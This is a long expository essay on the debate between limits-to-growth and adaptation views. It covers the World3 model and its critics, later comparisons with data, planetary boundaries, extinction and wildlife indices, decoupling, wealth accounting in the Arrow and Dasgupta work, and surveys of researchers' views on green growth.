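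*Terra Incognita*, published in August 2026 by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, projects an earlier peak, with population growth ending in 2056 at about 9 billion people. According to the Chinese report *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (红星新闻, 2026), they found fertility still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of levelling off in any of them. UN demographers assume that very low birth rates will stabilise or recover a little. Nobody has yet observed worldwide fertility below replacement, so past data are a poor guide to which assumption is better. People learned from the von Foerster forecast to be cautious about extrapolating growth, and a forecast that extends a decline for decades deserves some of the same caution.

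### How World3 produces overshoot

*The Limits to Growth* drew its conclusions from World3, a computer model more elaborate than a fitted curve. Dennis Meadows led the team that developed World3 from World2, a simpler model that the MIT engineer Jay Forrester had published in *World Dynamics* in 1971.

World3 consists of stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and the flows that change them. The main stocks are people, industrial capital (such as factories), farmland, non-renewable resources and long-lasting pollution. The model treats the world as one region and combines all minerals and fuels into a single resource. The simulation starts in 1900 and uses the stocks at each moment to calculate births, deaths, investment and pollution.

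Two feedbacks drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more equipment for building factories. Rising output also pays for fertiliser and health care, which improve food supplies and reduce deaths. But industry also uses up the resource and releases pollution, which eventually damages crops and shortens lives.

Depleting the resource slows growth because the remaining deposits are harder to exploit. In the original model, industry needs only 5% of its capital to obtain resources while more than 60% of the initial stock is left, but 20% when 40% is left and 50% when 30% is left. A simplified example shows how this turns growth into decline. Suppose the world has 100 units of industrial capital, which wear out over 14 years, so about 7.1 need replacing each year. Three units of capital produce one unit of output a year, and people reinvest 30% of output.

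| Capital needed to obtain resources | Yearly output | New investment | Change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.7 | 9.5 | +2.4 |
| 20% | 26.7 | 8.0 | +0.9 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 5.0 | −2.1 |

In the "standard run" of *The Limits to Growth*, which assumes no major change in the way the world has developed, the decline begins when industrial output falls. Farms then lose the machinery and fertiliser that industry supplied, food per person drops, and death rates rise.

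In the model, delays make the population overshoot instead of levelling off. Pollutants take about 20 years to do their full harm, and parents take a similar time to adjust the size of family they want. Even if every couple decided today to have two children, the population would keep growing as the children already alive became parents. By the time growth slows, there are more people and factories than the remaining resources and farmland can support.

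Doubling the model's initial resources did not prevent collapse, because industry grew for longer and produced so much pollution that food output collapsed. When the team added cleaner technology and higher crop yields, growth lasted longer but still ended because of land shortages or rising costs. The model settled at a steady level only when deliberate policies stopped both population and industrial capital from growing. Starting the same policies in 2000 instead of 1975 was too late to achieve this.

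Many critics have claimed that the book predicted the exhaustion of copper, oil and gold by 2000. The claim comes from a table of how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing exponentially. If reserves equal s years of current use and use grows at rate r, they last:

T = ln(1 + rs) / r

*The Limits to Growth* estimated that known copper reserves would last 36 years at the rate of use at the time, or 21 years if consumption kept growing by 4.6% a year. The same table gave 48 years for five times the known reserves, because the team expected miners to find more. The team used these figures to show how much growth shortens the life of a reserve. In the book's standard run, growth continues past 2000, and the book concluded that the world would reach its limits "sometime within the next one hundred years".

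The table was still a poor guide to how much copper would be available. Miners have since extracted more than twice the reserves known in 1970, and today's reserves are about three times the 1970 figure.

### Nordhaus against Forrester

Economists attacked the World models at once. In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), William Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not based any relationship in World2 on data. For example, he argued that births in the model rise as people become richer, whereas richer countries have lower birth rates. He also pointed out that the model had no prices, so scarcity gave nobody a reason to look for substitutes. When he added continuing technical progress or easier substitution, the model no longer collapsed.

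Forrester, Gilbert Low and Nathaniel Mass replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had taken single relationships out of the model and compared them with statistics in which everything changes at once. In the model, the birth rate depends on food, crowding and pollution as well as goods, and when all of these change together, the birth rate falls as living standards rise.

The reply answers the example about births better than it answers the main objection. Many sets of assumptions can reproduce a historical birth rate, and Nordhaus had shown that the choice between them determines whether the simulated world collapses. In 1973, a group at the University of Sussex made a similar point about World3 itself. They found that small, steady yearly improvements in finding resources and controlling pollution could delay or prevent the collapse. But neither Nordhaus nor the Sussex group could show that such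 improvements would continue for a century. Their criticism shows that World3 did not prove collapse likely, but it does not make continued growth certain.

### Comparisons with later data

Graham Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality*, compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the book's model runs. Population, food, industrial output and pollution were closest to the standard run, further from a run with rapid technical improvement, and furthest from one in which the world stabilised itself. This refutes the claim that events had disproved the model by 2000.

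Gaya Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared newer data with the 2004 version of World3. Two runs now fitted the data better than the standard run. One assumes twice the resources and ends in collapse caused by pollution, while the other assumes rapid technical improvement and ends in a milder decline. The runs hardly separate until about 2020, so she could not tell from her data which one the world was following.

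*Recalibration of Limits to Growth*, by Arjuna Nebel and three co-authors (2023), adjusted 35 of the model's parameters to match recent history as closely as possible. The recalibrated model still overshoots and declines, with peaks somewhat higher and a few years later than in the original standard run. The assumptions that produce the decline, such as how steeply extraction costs rise once most of the resource is gone, have little effect while plenty is left. Half a century of data from the growth phase therefore provides very little evidence about whether those assumptions are right, and does not confirm the collapse.

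A likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, makes this more precise. Suppose population, food and output had a 90% chance of all growing until 2020 under the limits view, and a 95% chance under the adaptation view. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, so someone who thought the two views equally likely beforehand should now give the limits view a probability of about 49%. A model can also match the data for a long time and then fail, as the doomsday equation did after fitting two thousand years of history and three decades of new data.

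Some observations would separate the two views much better. In World3, population falls because death rates rise, while in the projections of the UN and *Terra Incognita* it falls because births decline. A smaller population in 2060 would therefore support the limits view only if people were dying younger. An earlier sign would be a sustained rise in the share of world investment that goes into obtaining energy and materials, since in World3 such a rise hampers industry before its output peaks. The peaks that Nebel and co-authors project are close enough to be properly tested in the next ten or fifteen years.

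### Forecasts from the adaptation side

Simon and the futurist Herman Kahn edited *The Resourceful Earth* in 1984 as a reply to the *Global 2000 Report*. They forecast that the world of 2000 would be richer, better fed and "less crowded (though more populated)", with longer lives and cheaper minerals. They were right about income, food, life expectancy and most minerals, about which *Global 2000* had been much too gloomy.

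Several of their other judgements turned out badly. They wrote that the climate showed no signs of unusual and threatening change, but the Earth has since warmed by almost one degree Celsius. They said the world's fish catch had resumed its long rise. The catch rose for another twelve years, but the catch of wild sea fish has been roughly flat since 1996, and fish farms have supplied nearly all the growth in fish production since then. They saw no persuasive reason to expect oil prices to rise in the coming decades. Oil became cheaper for about fifteen years, but between 2011 and 2014 it cost far more than in 1984, even after adjusting for inflation.

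Their worst technological forecast was about energy. They thought sunlight and wind were too dilute to compete for much of the world's energy needs, and that nuclear power would probably be much cheaper than coal. Solar panels have since become more than 90% cheaper, and sun and wind now produce over a seventh of the world's electricity, while new nuclear plants in America and Europe have become extremely expensive. The mistake is awkward for Simon's critics as well as his admirers, because he expected too little from invention.

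Kahn also overestimated population growth. In *The Next 200 Years* (1976), he and two colleagues expected about 15 billion people in 2176, about 50% more than the UN's projected peak. He and Ehrlich disagreed about whether the world could support such numbers, but both expected a larger population than now seems likely.

Simon's later forecasts were grander and harder to test. In 1995 he wrote that material life would keep improving for most people "indefinitely", and that most of humanity would reach Western living standards within a century or two. He also claimed that existing technology could supply an ever-growing population for the next seven billion years. This is impossible because, as Stiglitz pointed out, a growing population would eventually outweigh the Earth. The physicist Albert Bartlett reported that Simon had meant seven million years, but the same objection rules that out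 too.

Ehrlich's worst errors were about food, where farmers could respond to shortages and governments wanted them to. *The Resourceful Earth* was most wrong about the climate and wild fish, which have no owner to charge people for using them.

### Whether the warnings prevented the disasters

A warning can lead people to prevent what it predicts. If a smoker quits after his doctor warns that he will die young, his long life does not show that the doctor was wrong. According to PaperBackSwap, a book-exchange site, Ehrlich defended his forecasts in a similar way, arguing that there were fewer famines partly because birth rates fell, as his book had urged.

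Ehrlich's forecast is hard to defend this way because he wrote that people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. If crash programmes saved them, the forecast was still wrong. The defence works better for his general claim that people had to grow more food and have fewer children.

*The Population Bomb* could not have caused the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice, because Ehrlich's book came out in May 1968, when the spread was already under way. The Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government began breeding better wheat in 1943. In 1966 breeders in the Philippines released the rice variety IR8, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed. India's wheat harvest in the spring of 1968 beat the previous record by about a third. William Gaud, an American official, coined the phrase "green revolution" that March. Ehrlich had also called for an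 end to emergency food aid to India, which he considered hopeless. Following that advice would have made famine more likely.

Older warnings deserve more credit, because fear of hunger and overpopulation, along with fear of communism, helped persuade foundations and governments to pay for crop research in the 1940s and 1950s. Norman Borlaug, who bred the Mexican wheat, shared part of the limits view, saying in his 1970 Nobel lecture that the new crops had given humanity a breathing space of about three decades and that population growth still had to slow. Simon's mechanism depends on people noticing a shortage and acting, and in this case many of them were scientists and officials responding to warnings rather than to prices.

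Birth rates fell too late to explain the absence of famine in the 1970s. If the birth rate had stayed at its 1968 level, the world would have had perhaps 150 million more people in 1980, about 3% of the total, all of them children under twelve. The world's grain harvest grew by about a third over the same period. Larger harvests made much more difference in those years, although lower birth rates have made later decades easier.

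World fertility was already falling slowly when *The Population Bomb* appeared. India had set up a national family planning programme in 1952, and South Korea did so in 1962. In China, fertility dropped from about six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by 1979, during a campaign for later marriage and smaller families. The one-child policy followed in 1980. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has traced that policy partly to Song Jian, a missile scientist who had met European researchers working on models in the style of the Club of Rome. The limits view therefore probably influenced the one-child policy, but most of China's fertility decline had happened before the policy began.

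The defence is much stronger for the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage it. The United States banned most of these sprays in 1978. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the main gases by about half, and in 1990 to phase them out. Production then collapsed, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Each step followed the warning, and scientists can calculate how much worse the damage would have been without the treaty.

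## Evidence on nature that has no market price

Many ecologists think the limits that matter most are in the climate, soils, wild fish and living species, where markets give little or no warning, as with the ozone layer. They therefore regard metals as the wrong thing to bet on.

Fish have a price once somebody lands them, but a fish in the open sea belongs to whoever catches it. When cod becomes scarce, its higher price pays for more boats and longer trips, which shrink the stock further, the reverse of Simon's mechanism. Boats took about 800,000 tonnes of cod off Newfoundland and Labrador in 1968. The stock later collapsed, and Canada closed the commercial fishery in 1992 and reopened it only in 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes. Economists reply that the problem was a lack of ownership. Many stocks have done better where governments capped the catch and gave fishers tradable shares of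 it, as Iceland did.

Most unpriced resources are harder to divide into shares than cod. HM Treasury's *The Economics of Biodiversity* (2021), a review led by the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta, notes that much of nature moves about or lies out of sight, so people often cannot trace who damaged it. Governments also spend an estimated $4 to $6 trillion a year on subsidies that harm nature, which is consistent with Simon's view that governments are to blame for many environmental problems.

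### Nine planetary boundaries

Without prices, researchers have to choose physical quantities to measure. In 2009 Johan Rockström, a Swedish environmental scientist, and 28 co-authors proposed nine limits within which humanity could operate safely. They cover climate, biodiversity, cleared land, fresh water, nitrogen and phosphorus from fertiliser, ocean acidity, synthetic substances such as plastics, airborne particles, and the ozone layer. The baseline is the Holocene, the mild period that began about 11,700 years ago and in which people took up farming.

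For each process, scientists pick one or two quantities and draw two lines, one where the safe zone ends and one where the high-risk zone starts. For carbon dioxide, the lines are at 350 and 450 parts per million, and the air contained 423, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*, a report on the 2025 assessment.

The latest assessment, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), reports that humanity has crossed seven of the nine boundaries. The count was six in 2024 and rose when ocean acidity crossed its boundary in 2025. Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) places climate, the living world, fertiliser flows and synthetic substances in the high-risk zone. Climate is in that zone because its second measure, the extra heat that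 human activity traps, is far above its upper threshold. Only airborne particles and the ozone layer remain within their boundaries. They are also the only two to have improved over the past decade, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026).

Critics doubt that all nine boundaries are limits. In 2012 Linus Blomqvist, Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger of the Breakthrough Institute argued that six of them have no known global threshold. Fertiliser runoff, for example, kills marine life in the Gulf of Mexico without bringing the planet closer to a tipping point. Fertiliser also helps feed about half of humanity, a benefit that the framework does not count. Some ecologists agree with part of this criticism. José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm wrote in 2018 that the boundary for biodiversity had no scientific basis and might encourage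 governments to think that damage short of the boundary was harmless.

Defenders answer that the boundaries mark rising risk. IEMA's *Six out of nine planetary boundaries breached, scientists warn* notes that crossing one does not bring drastic change overnight. This is fair, but it makes the count of "seven of nine" less informative, since the count depends on where scientists draw the boundaries and how they group the processes. The underlying measurements are better evidence, and they show that pressure on all seven is at its highest recorded level.

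Yet people have become healthier and better fed while these pressures grew. In 2010 Ciara Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues called this the "environmentalist's paradox". They thought food production explained much of it, because more food improves lives even when other parts of nature decline. Technology may also have made people less dependent on ecosystems, or the harm may take decades to appear. The first two explanations support the adaptation view. The third, which the researchers could not rule out, supports the limits view.

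### Extinctions and wildlife counts

HM Treasury reports that species are dying out 100 to 1,000 times faster than the baseline rate. The range is wide partly because nobody knows the baseline well. In 2015 Gerardo Ceballos, Ehrlich and four colleagues counted about 35 mammal species that had died out since 1900, from a total of roughly 5,500:

35 / (5,500 species × 114 years) ≈ 56 extinctions per million species-years

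One study assumed a normal rate of two extinctions per million species-years, which makes the modern rate for mammals, based on 35 extinctions, 28 times normal. That same year, another group, which included Pimm, estimated the normal rate at 0.1, which makes the modern rate 560 times normal for the same 35 extinctions. Mammals are disappearing much faster than usual by either estimate, but the multiple depends as much on the normal rate, which is estimated from fossils and evolutionary family trees, as on recent extinctions.

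Forecasts of extinction are less certain than these counts. In 1979 the ecologist Norman Myers suggested that the world might lose 40,000 species a year. Simon objected that the recorded rate was about one a year, and that Myers had assumed the larger figure instead of measuring it. Simon was right that Myers had assumed his figure, but recorded extinctions are only a minimum, because biologists have never described most insects and other small animals.

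Ecologists later relied more on a rule linking the number of species S to the area of habitat A:

S = cA^z

The species-area relationship, with a typical exponent (z) of 0.25, predicts that a forest that loses 90% of its area will eventually lose 44% of its species. Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell showed in 2011 that this method overestimates immediate losses, because it takes a larger area to remove every member of a species than to find the first one. But the surviving populations may be too small to last, so some of the predicted extinctions may come later.

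The best-known measure of wildlife is the Living Planet Index, from the conservation group WWF and the Zoological Society of London. Its 2024 edition reported an average decline of 73% in monitored populations of vertebrates between 1970 and 2020. The index averages the proportional changes in these populations, but newspapers often misreport the result as a loss of 73% of wild animals. If one colony shrinks from 100 birds to 10 and another grows from 1,000 to 1,900, the number of birds rises by 74% while the index falls by 56%.

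A few extreme cases can therefore dominate the result. Brian Leung and colleagues found in 2020 that removing 356 of about 14,700 populations turned an average decline of more than half into a slight increase. This suggests severe losses in some places, with no clear overall trend in most of the rest. It does not show that wildlife is safe, because those 356 populations really were collapsing.

None of these measures shows how much a loss harms people. The passenger pigeon died out in 1914 without any visible effect on the American economy. The near-disappearance of India's vultures in the 1990s did far more harm. Farmers had begun giving cattle a cheap painkiller that poisons vultures feeding on the carcasses. Rotting carcasses then fouled the water, and stray dogs, which spread rabies, replaced the vultures as scavengers. The vultures' scavenging had no market price, and nobody knew its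 value until most of the birds had died. The economists Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan estimated in 2024 that their loss caused about 500,000 extra human deaths in five years.

### Emissions and materials compared with income

Many economists expect growth to become less damaging as people get richer. Researchers test this by looking for decoupling, which is relative if environmental damage grows more slowly than income and absolute if damage falls while income rises. Green growth, meaning growth that is compatible with the environment, requires absolute decoupling wherever damage is already too high.

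Between 1990 and 2024 the world economy grew about 2.6-fold, while carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about two thirds, so emissions per dollar of output fell by more than a third. Some rich countries have reduced their total emissions. Britain has roughly halved the emissions from its own territory since 1990. Critics point out that Britain now imports many goods it once made, which moves the emissions elsewhere. Counting the emissions from making these imports makes the fall smaller but does not eliminate it.

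Decoupling fast enough is the harder problem. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel reported in 2023 that 11 of 36 high-income countries had achieved absolute decoupling between 2013 and 2019, counting emissions from imports. At the rates they had reached, these countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%. That pace was far too slow for the climate targets governments have agreed. The 220-year figure is less useful as a forecast, because solar panels and batteries have since become much cheaper.

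There has been less progress on materials. The world extracted about 31 billion tonnes in 1970 and 95 billion in 2020, while the economy grew roughly fourfold. Several rich countries seemed to be using less material as they grew, but Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues found in 2015 that much of this improvement disappeared when the count included materials used abroad to make those countries' imports. The measure's main weakness is that it counts only weight. Sand, gravel and similar minerals make up about half the total, and a tonne of gravel does far less damage than a tonne of coal.

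### What the two camps agreed in 1995

In 1994 a small group of ecologists and economists met in an archipelago near Stockholm to see whether they could agree about growth. Arrow, Bolin and colleagues published the result in *Science* the next year as *Economic Growth, Carrying Capacity, and the Environment*. Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, had ten co-authors, including Dasgupta, the ecologist C. S. Holling, and David Pimentel, who later co-wrote *Population crash*.

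Arrow and colleagues began with evidence that pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are richer, a pattern Simon also expected. They accepted the pattern for sulphur, soot and dirty water, which cause harm nearby and soon, but not for carbon dioxide, which tended to rise with income, or for stocks such as soil and forests. A country might also reduce one pollutant by producing more of another, or by moving dirty industry abroad.

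Both sides made concessions. The economists signed a statement that the resource base is finite, that the planet's carrying capacity has limits, and that growth is no substitute for environmental policy. The ecologists agreed that a single number for human carrying capacity "would be meaningless", because it depends on technology, on what people want and on how ecosystems change. The group also accepted that growth might continue for some time despite finite resources, if people received accurate signals of scarcity.

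They proposed paying more attention to resilience, the amount of disturbance an ecosystem can absorb before it flips into a different state. A clear lake can take in some phosphorus from farms and sewage with little harm. If more flows in, algae block the light, the plants on the bottom die, and the loosened mud releases more phosphorus. The lake can turn murky within a month. The group advised caution because such flips are hard to predict and often irreversible, but it did not say how close the world was to any of them.

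### Wealth as a common measure

A second joint paper, *Are We Consuming Too Much?* (Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004), supplied a way to add up gains and losses. Eleven people wrote it, including Ehrlich and Stephen Schneider, who had offered Simon the 15 bets nine years earlier. The paper judges an economy by its wealth, meaning everything the economy can use to produce well-being in future. In the Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *How should nature be included in the economy?*, the economist Matthew Agarwala compares national income to the size of a baker's pie, and wealth to what remains in the pantry for tomorrow's pie.

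The pantry contains produced capital (such as roads and machines), human capital (such as skills and health) and natural capital (such as forests, soils, fisheries and the climate). A society sustains its wealth if:

p₁ × ΔProduced + p₂ × ΔHuman + p₃ × ΔNatural ≥ 0

Each Δ is a change in quantity over the year. Each p is a shadow price, the amount one more unit would add to the well-being of present and future people. It can differ greatly from the market price.

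Suppose a coastal country adds $60 million worth of ports and $20 million worth of schooling in a year, while its fish stock shrinks by 40,000 tonnes. The country has become richer if a tonne of fish left in the sea is worth less than $2,000, and poorer if it is worth more. At $1,000 a tonne, the loss of fish is $40 million and the country is $40 million richer. If a tonne is worth $3,000, because those fish would have bred and fed people for decades, the loss is $120 million and the country is $40 million poorer.

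Both camps could accept this rule because it does not settle how easily machines can replace nature. Someone who thinks they can do so easily will enter a low shadow price for nature, while someone who thinks the fish stock is near collapse will enter a very high one. They can then argue about the shadow price instead of a whole outlook, although agreeing on the price may be just as hard.

Arrow and colleagues applied the rule to data from about 1970 to 2001, with an allowance for better technology.

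| Yearly growth per head (%) | Income | Wealth without technology | Wealth with technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7.8 | 2.1 | 8.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| United States | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| India | 3.0 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.0 | −3.1 | −2.6 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.7 | −3.4 | −3.8 |

Ehrlich thus co-authored a table in which American and British wealth was growing. But because data were lacking, the calculation left out soil, fisheries, fresh water and biodiversity, the assets that worry ecologists most. The results also depend on a guess about the ratio of total wealth to yearly income. With a higher ratio, wealth per head falls in the United States, India, Bangladesh and Nepal.

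The group agreed more firmly about policy. Taxes, regulations or clearer property rights would help whether or not total wealth is falling, because most natural resources are too cheap. They did not accuse poor countries of consuming too much, since people there need more consumption and more investment. They also accepted that correct prices cannot guarantee a sustainable future. If people give less weight to the well-being of later generations, even a perfectly efficient economy may run down its resources until consumption falls.

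The two papers left open how far other assets can replace nature, where the thresholds lie, and whether rich countries owe part of their growing wealth to underpriced resources from poor ones. Most of the economists already studied the environment, so the papers are weak evidence of what economists in general would accept. But they show that prominent members of both camps could agree on a method and several policies without settling who was right about the future.

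### The Dasgupta Review and its critics

Dasgupta extended this approach in his review for HM Treasury, which estimates that between 1992 and 2014 the world's produced capital per person doubled and human capital per person rose by about 13%, while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40%. Adding these changes together requires weights, which the United Nations Environment Programme's *Inclusive Wealth Report 2018* provides. In its accounts, produced capital made up about 21% of the world's wealth in 2014, human capital 59% and natural capital 20%. Together, these figures allow a rough estimate of wealth per person in 1992, with the 2014 level set at 100.

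| Wealth per person | 1992 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced capital | 10.5 | 21 | +10.5 |
| Human capital | 52 | 59 | +7 |
| Natural capital | 33 | 20 | −13 |
| Total | 96 | 100 | +4 |

On these figures, the average person became slightly wealthier, but would have become poorer if nature were worth about a third more than the accounts assume. The accounts omit or underprice much of nature, so an error of that size is quite possible. They therefore cannot show whether the growth of those years was sustainable.

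Much of the fall of nearly 40% in natural capital per person reflects population growth. World population grew by about a third in this period, so natural capital per person would have fallen by 25% even if none had disappeared. The total stock shrank by about 20%. According to the review, humanity would also need 1.6 Earths to maintain its present living standards. That estimate uses the ecological footprint, which converts human demands into areas of land and sea. Blomqvist and colleagues showed in 2013 that virtually all the excess over one Earth consists of hypothetical forest needed to absorb carbon dioxide. The figure is therefore mainly a warning about the climate and provides little evidence about soils or fisheries.

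The review gave ecologists much of what they had asked for. Dasgupta wrote that economies are embedded in nature, that technology alone would not be enough, and that strict limits on quantities often make more economic sense than prices when ecosystems may collapse without warning. Some ecological economists still rejected it. Spash and Hache (2021), in *The Dasgupta Review deconstructed*, accused Dasgupta of reducing life on Earth to a portfolio of assets and protecting economic growth from criticism.

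They also argued that the way economists value capital is circular. Economists value an asset by discounting its future returns at an interest rate, but that rate is itself the return on capital, whose value they have not yet established. This is an old and serious problem in economic theory, though it affects factories as much as forests. Their complaint about endless growth is weaker. They quoted Dasgupta saying that income and wealth can grow indefinitely "even as they tend to finite limits". This is possible, because an economy that grew by half its present size, then by a quarter, then by an eighth, and so on, would keep growing forever without doubling.

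Spangenberg, in *Blind Spots of Interdisciplinary Collaboration*, raises a different objection, that a price measures the value of one more glass of water but not the value of all the fresh water on Earth. Wealth accounts avoid part of this objection because they need to value only changes. But a 20% change in the world's natural capital is far larger than the small changes that prices measure.

Mainstream economists had objections too. Nicolas Treich of the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse called the review wonderful, but complained that it values other species only for what they do for humans. He also doubted the common claim that protecting nature benefits everyone, because protection usually costs the economy something.

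Someone who holds the adaptation view could add that the table above leaves out new knowledge, which lets people get more from each hectare and tonne. In the 2004 paper, allowing for technology changed India's wealth from falling to rising. However, Arrow and colleagues warned that such allowances may be too large. Statisticians usually measure technical progress as the growth not explained by labour and machines, so when a country uses up its forests and oil faster, some of the extra output is counted as technical progress.

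## Surveys of what economists and environmental scientists believe

The joint papers of 1995 and 2004 show what a few prominent economists and ecologists could agree on, but not how many of their colleagues would have agreed. Several teams have since surveyed much larger groups. Their results depend heavily on whom they invited, who answered and how they worded the questions.

### Estimates of climate damage

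For an early survey, published in 1994, William Nordhaus asked 19 experts, about half of them economists, how much a warming of 3°C by 2090 would cost the world economy. The median answer was 1.9% of world output, but the natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as the mainstream economists'. Stephen Schneider, who later challenged Simon to a second bet, was on the panel. Schneider recalled that Nordhaus suggested the people who knew most about the economy were optimistic, and that he told Nordhaus the people who knew most about nature were worried.

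Nordhaus chose the panel himself and included only a handful of natural scientists, so one or two different choices could have changed the ratio greatly. Economists who study the climate have also become more worried since then. PreventionWeb's *Gauging economic consensus on climate change* describes a survey of 738 economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. They expected it to slow world growth and widen inequality, and were more alarmed than economists had been five years earlier. The survey did not include natural scientists, so it cannot show how far the gap between the disciplines has closed.

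### When seven research fields expect growth to end

The most detailed comparison of the two camps is a 2015 survey by Stefan Drews and Jeroen van den Bergh. They listed 7,434 researchers who had written about growth and the environment or published in leading journals of economics or environmental science. About 12% of those they could reach replied, 814 people in all. *Public and Scientific Opinion on Climate Policy, Economic Growth and the Environment* (Drews 2016) sorts the respondents into seven fields, including ecological economics, which treats the economy as part of the ecosystem and developed partly from the work of Georgescu-Roegen and Daly.

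One question was when economic growth in rich countries would permanently end. The table leaves out respondents with no opinion, who made up 12% to 30% of each field.

| Field | Respondents | Never | At some point | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth economists | 34 | 56% | 33% | 12% |
| Environmental and resource economists | 228 | 50% | 28% | 9% |
| Growth economists who also study the environment | 31 | 39% | 42% | 23% |
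| Other economists | 75 | 37% | 37% | 7% |
| Environmental social scientists | 156 | 25% | 46% | 21% |
| Ecological economists | 131 | 20% | 53% | 26% |
| Environmental scientists | 159 | 20% | 59% | 30% |

The limits view is clearly more common among environmental scientists and the adaptation view among economists, but each field has a sizeable minority on the other side. A fifth of the environmental scientists thought growth would never end, and a third of the growth economists thought it would end.

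*Scientists' views on economic growth versus the environment* (Drews and van den Bergh, 2017) reported substantial disagreement between fields on almost every question. There was more agreement on some of the 16 statements that respondents rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Four fifths agreed that gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, is a flawed measure of social welfare, and the fields hardly differed on this. Most respondents also rejected extreme claims on both sides. About 73% disagreed that technology can solve all the environmental problems that come with growth, and 62% disagreed that growth always harms the environment.

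Respondents were also fairly united about the climate. Drews told them that emissions per unit of GDP had fallen by less than 1.5% a year since 1970, and that keeping warming below 2°C while incomes kept growing would require a fall of at least 4.4% a year. He then asked whether the world could achieve both goals, and 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely, while only 19% thought it likely. Economists were still less pessimistic than respondents from other fields, but giving everyone the same two numbers may have narrowed the disagreement, because respondents no longer had to rely on their own impressions of how fast economies were becoming cleaner.

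Drews suspected that critics of growth were especially keen to take part. The sample also included more ecological economists (131) than economists from outside environmental economics, ecological economics and the study of growth and the environment (109). He therefore trusted the comparisons between fields more than the overall totals. That seems right, although the comparisons could also mislead if critics were keener to reply in some fields than in others.

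### Why support for green growth varies from 27% to 59%

Surveys differ widely on how many researchers favour green growth. The usual alternatives are agrowth (indifference to growth as a goal) and degrowth (a planned reduction of production and consumption). Van den Bergh is a leading advocate of agrowth.

When Drews asked which policy rich countries should follow, 42% of the 814 researchers chose green growth, 31% agrowth and 17% degrowth. Fewer than 1% wanted growth whatever its effect on the environment. In *Opinion clusters in academic and public debates on growth-vs-environment*, Drews, Savin and van den Bergh (2019) reanalysed the same survey, using a statistical method to group people who answered the 16 statements similarly. This put only 31% in the group they labelled green growth, with 44% in agrowth and 25% in degrowth. They had to leave out 143 people who had skipped a statement,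 but their tests found no sign that this had distorted the results. The share sceptical of green growth, counting agrowth and degrowth together, was 69% by this method, compared with 48% when researchers chose a policy directly.

King, Savin and Drews, in *Shades of green growth scepticism among climate policy researchers*, used a shorter version of this method. In late 2021 they wrote to 15,070 addresses of people who had published on climate policy, and 789 replied, or about 5%. They sorted the 764 who answered all the questions about growth by how far they agreed with three statements:

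- Growth is essential for improving people's life satisfaction.
- Growth is necessary to pay for environmental protection.
- Rich countries may have to give up growth so that poor people can reach a fair standard of living.

In one survey, 27% of respondents favoured green growth, 45% agrowth and 28% degrowth, so 73% counted as sceptical of green growth. However, *Green growth beliefs* (Suter, Strahm and colleagues, 2025) asked 3,028 academics in 101 countries whether green growth is feasible, and 59% endorsed it.

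| Survey | Who answered | How it measured opinion | Green growth | Agrowth | Degrowth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drews | 814 researchers in many fields | Choice of policy | 42% | 31% | 17% |
| Drews and colleagues | 671 of the same people | Grouping by 16 statements | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| King and colleagues | 764 climate policy researchers | Grouping by 3 statements | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Suter and colleagues | 3,028 academics | Views on feasibility | 59% | – | – |

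The last two results do not contradict each other, because the three statements that King and colleagues used are mainly about whether people need growth, and none is about whether growth can be made compatible with a healthy environment. Suppose 59 out of 100 researchers think green growth is possible, but 32 of those 59 also think that people in rich countries could be just as happy without growth. Support for green growth would be 59% in a survey about feasibility, but it might be 27% in a survey about need, if those 32 were counted in the agrowth group.

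Sampling also matters. In the survey by King and colleagues, nearly half the respondents came from the EU, and about 86% of these were sceptical of green growth. More than half of the researchers from outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, favoured it, so a survey with more Asian and African researchers would have found more support. But sampling is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because nearly all the respondents would have had to come from outside the OECD for support to reach 59% on this measure.

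King and colleagues suggest that experts in richer countries come to believe that further growth does more harm than good. The answers may also differ because respondents were thinking of different countries. The statements about life satisfaction and environmental protection do not name a country, so an Indian researcher may have had India in mind and a Danish researcher Denmark. Both could agree that India needs growth more than Denmark does and still give opposite answers.

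Some surveys sample groups that are likely to favour one answer. Most of the 461 sustainability scholars in one survey thought that affluent countries need to look beyond growth, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Pathways to global sustainability revealed through a worldwide survey of experts*. People who doubt that the present economy is sustainable have an obvious reason to enter that field, so the result is weak evidence of what academics in general believe.

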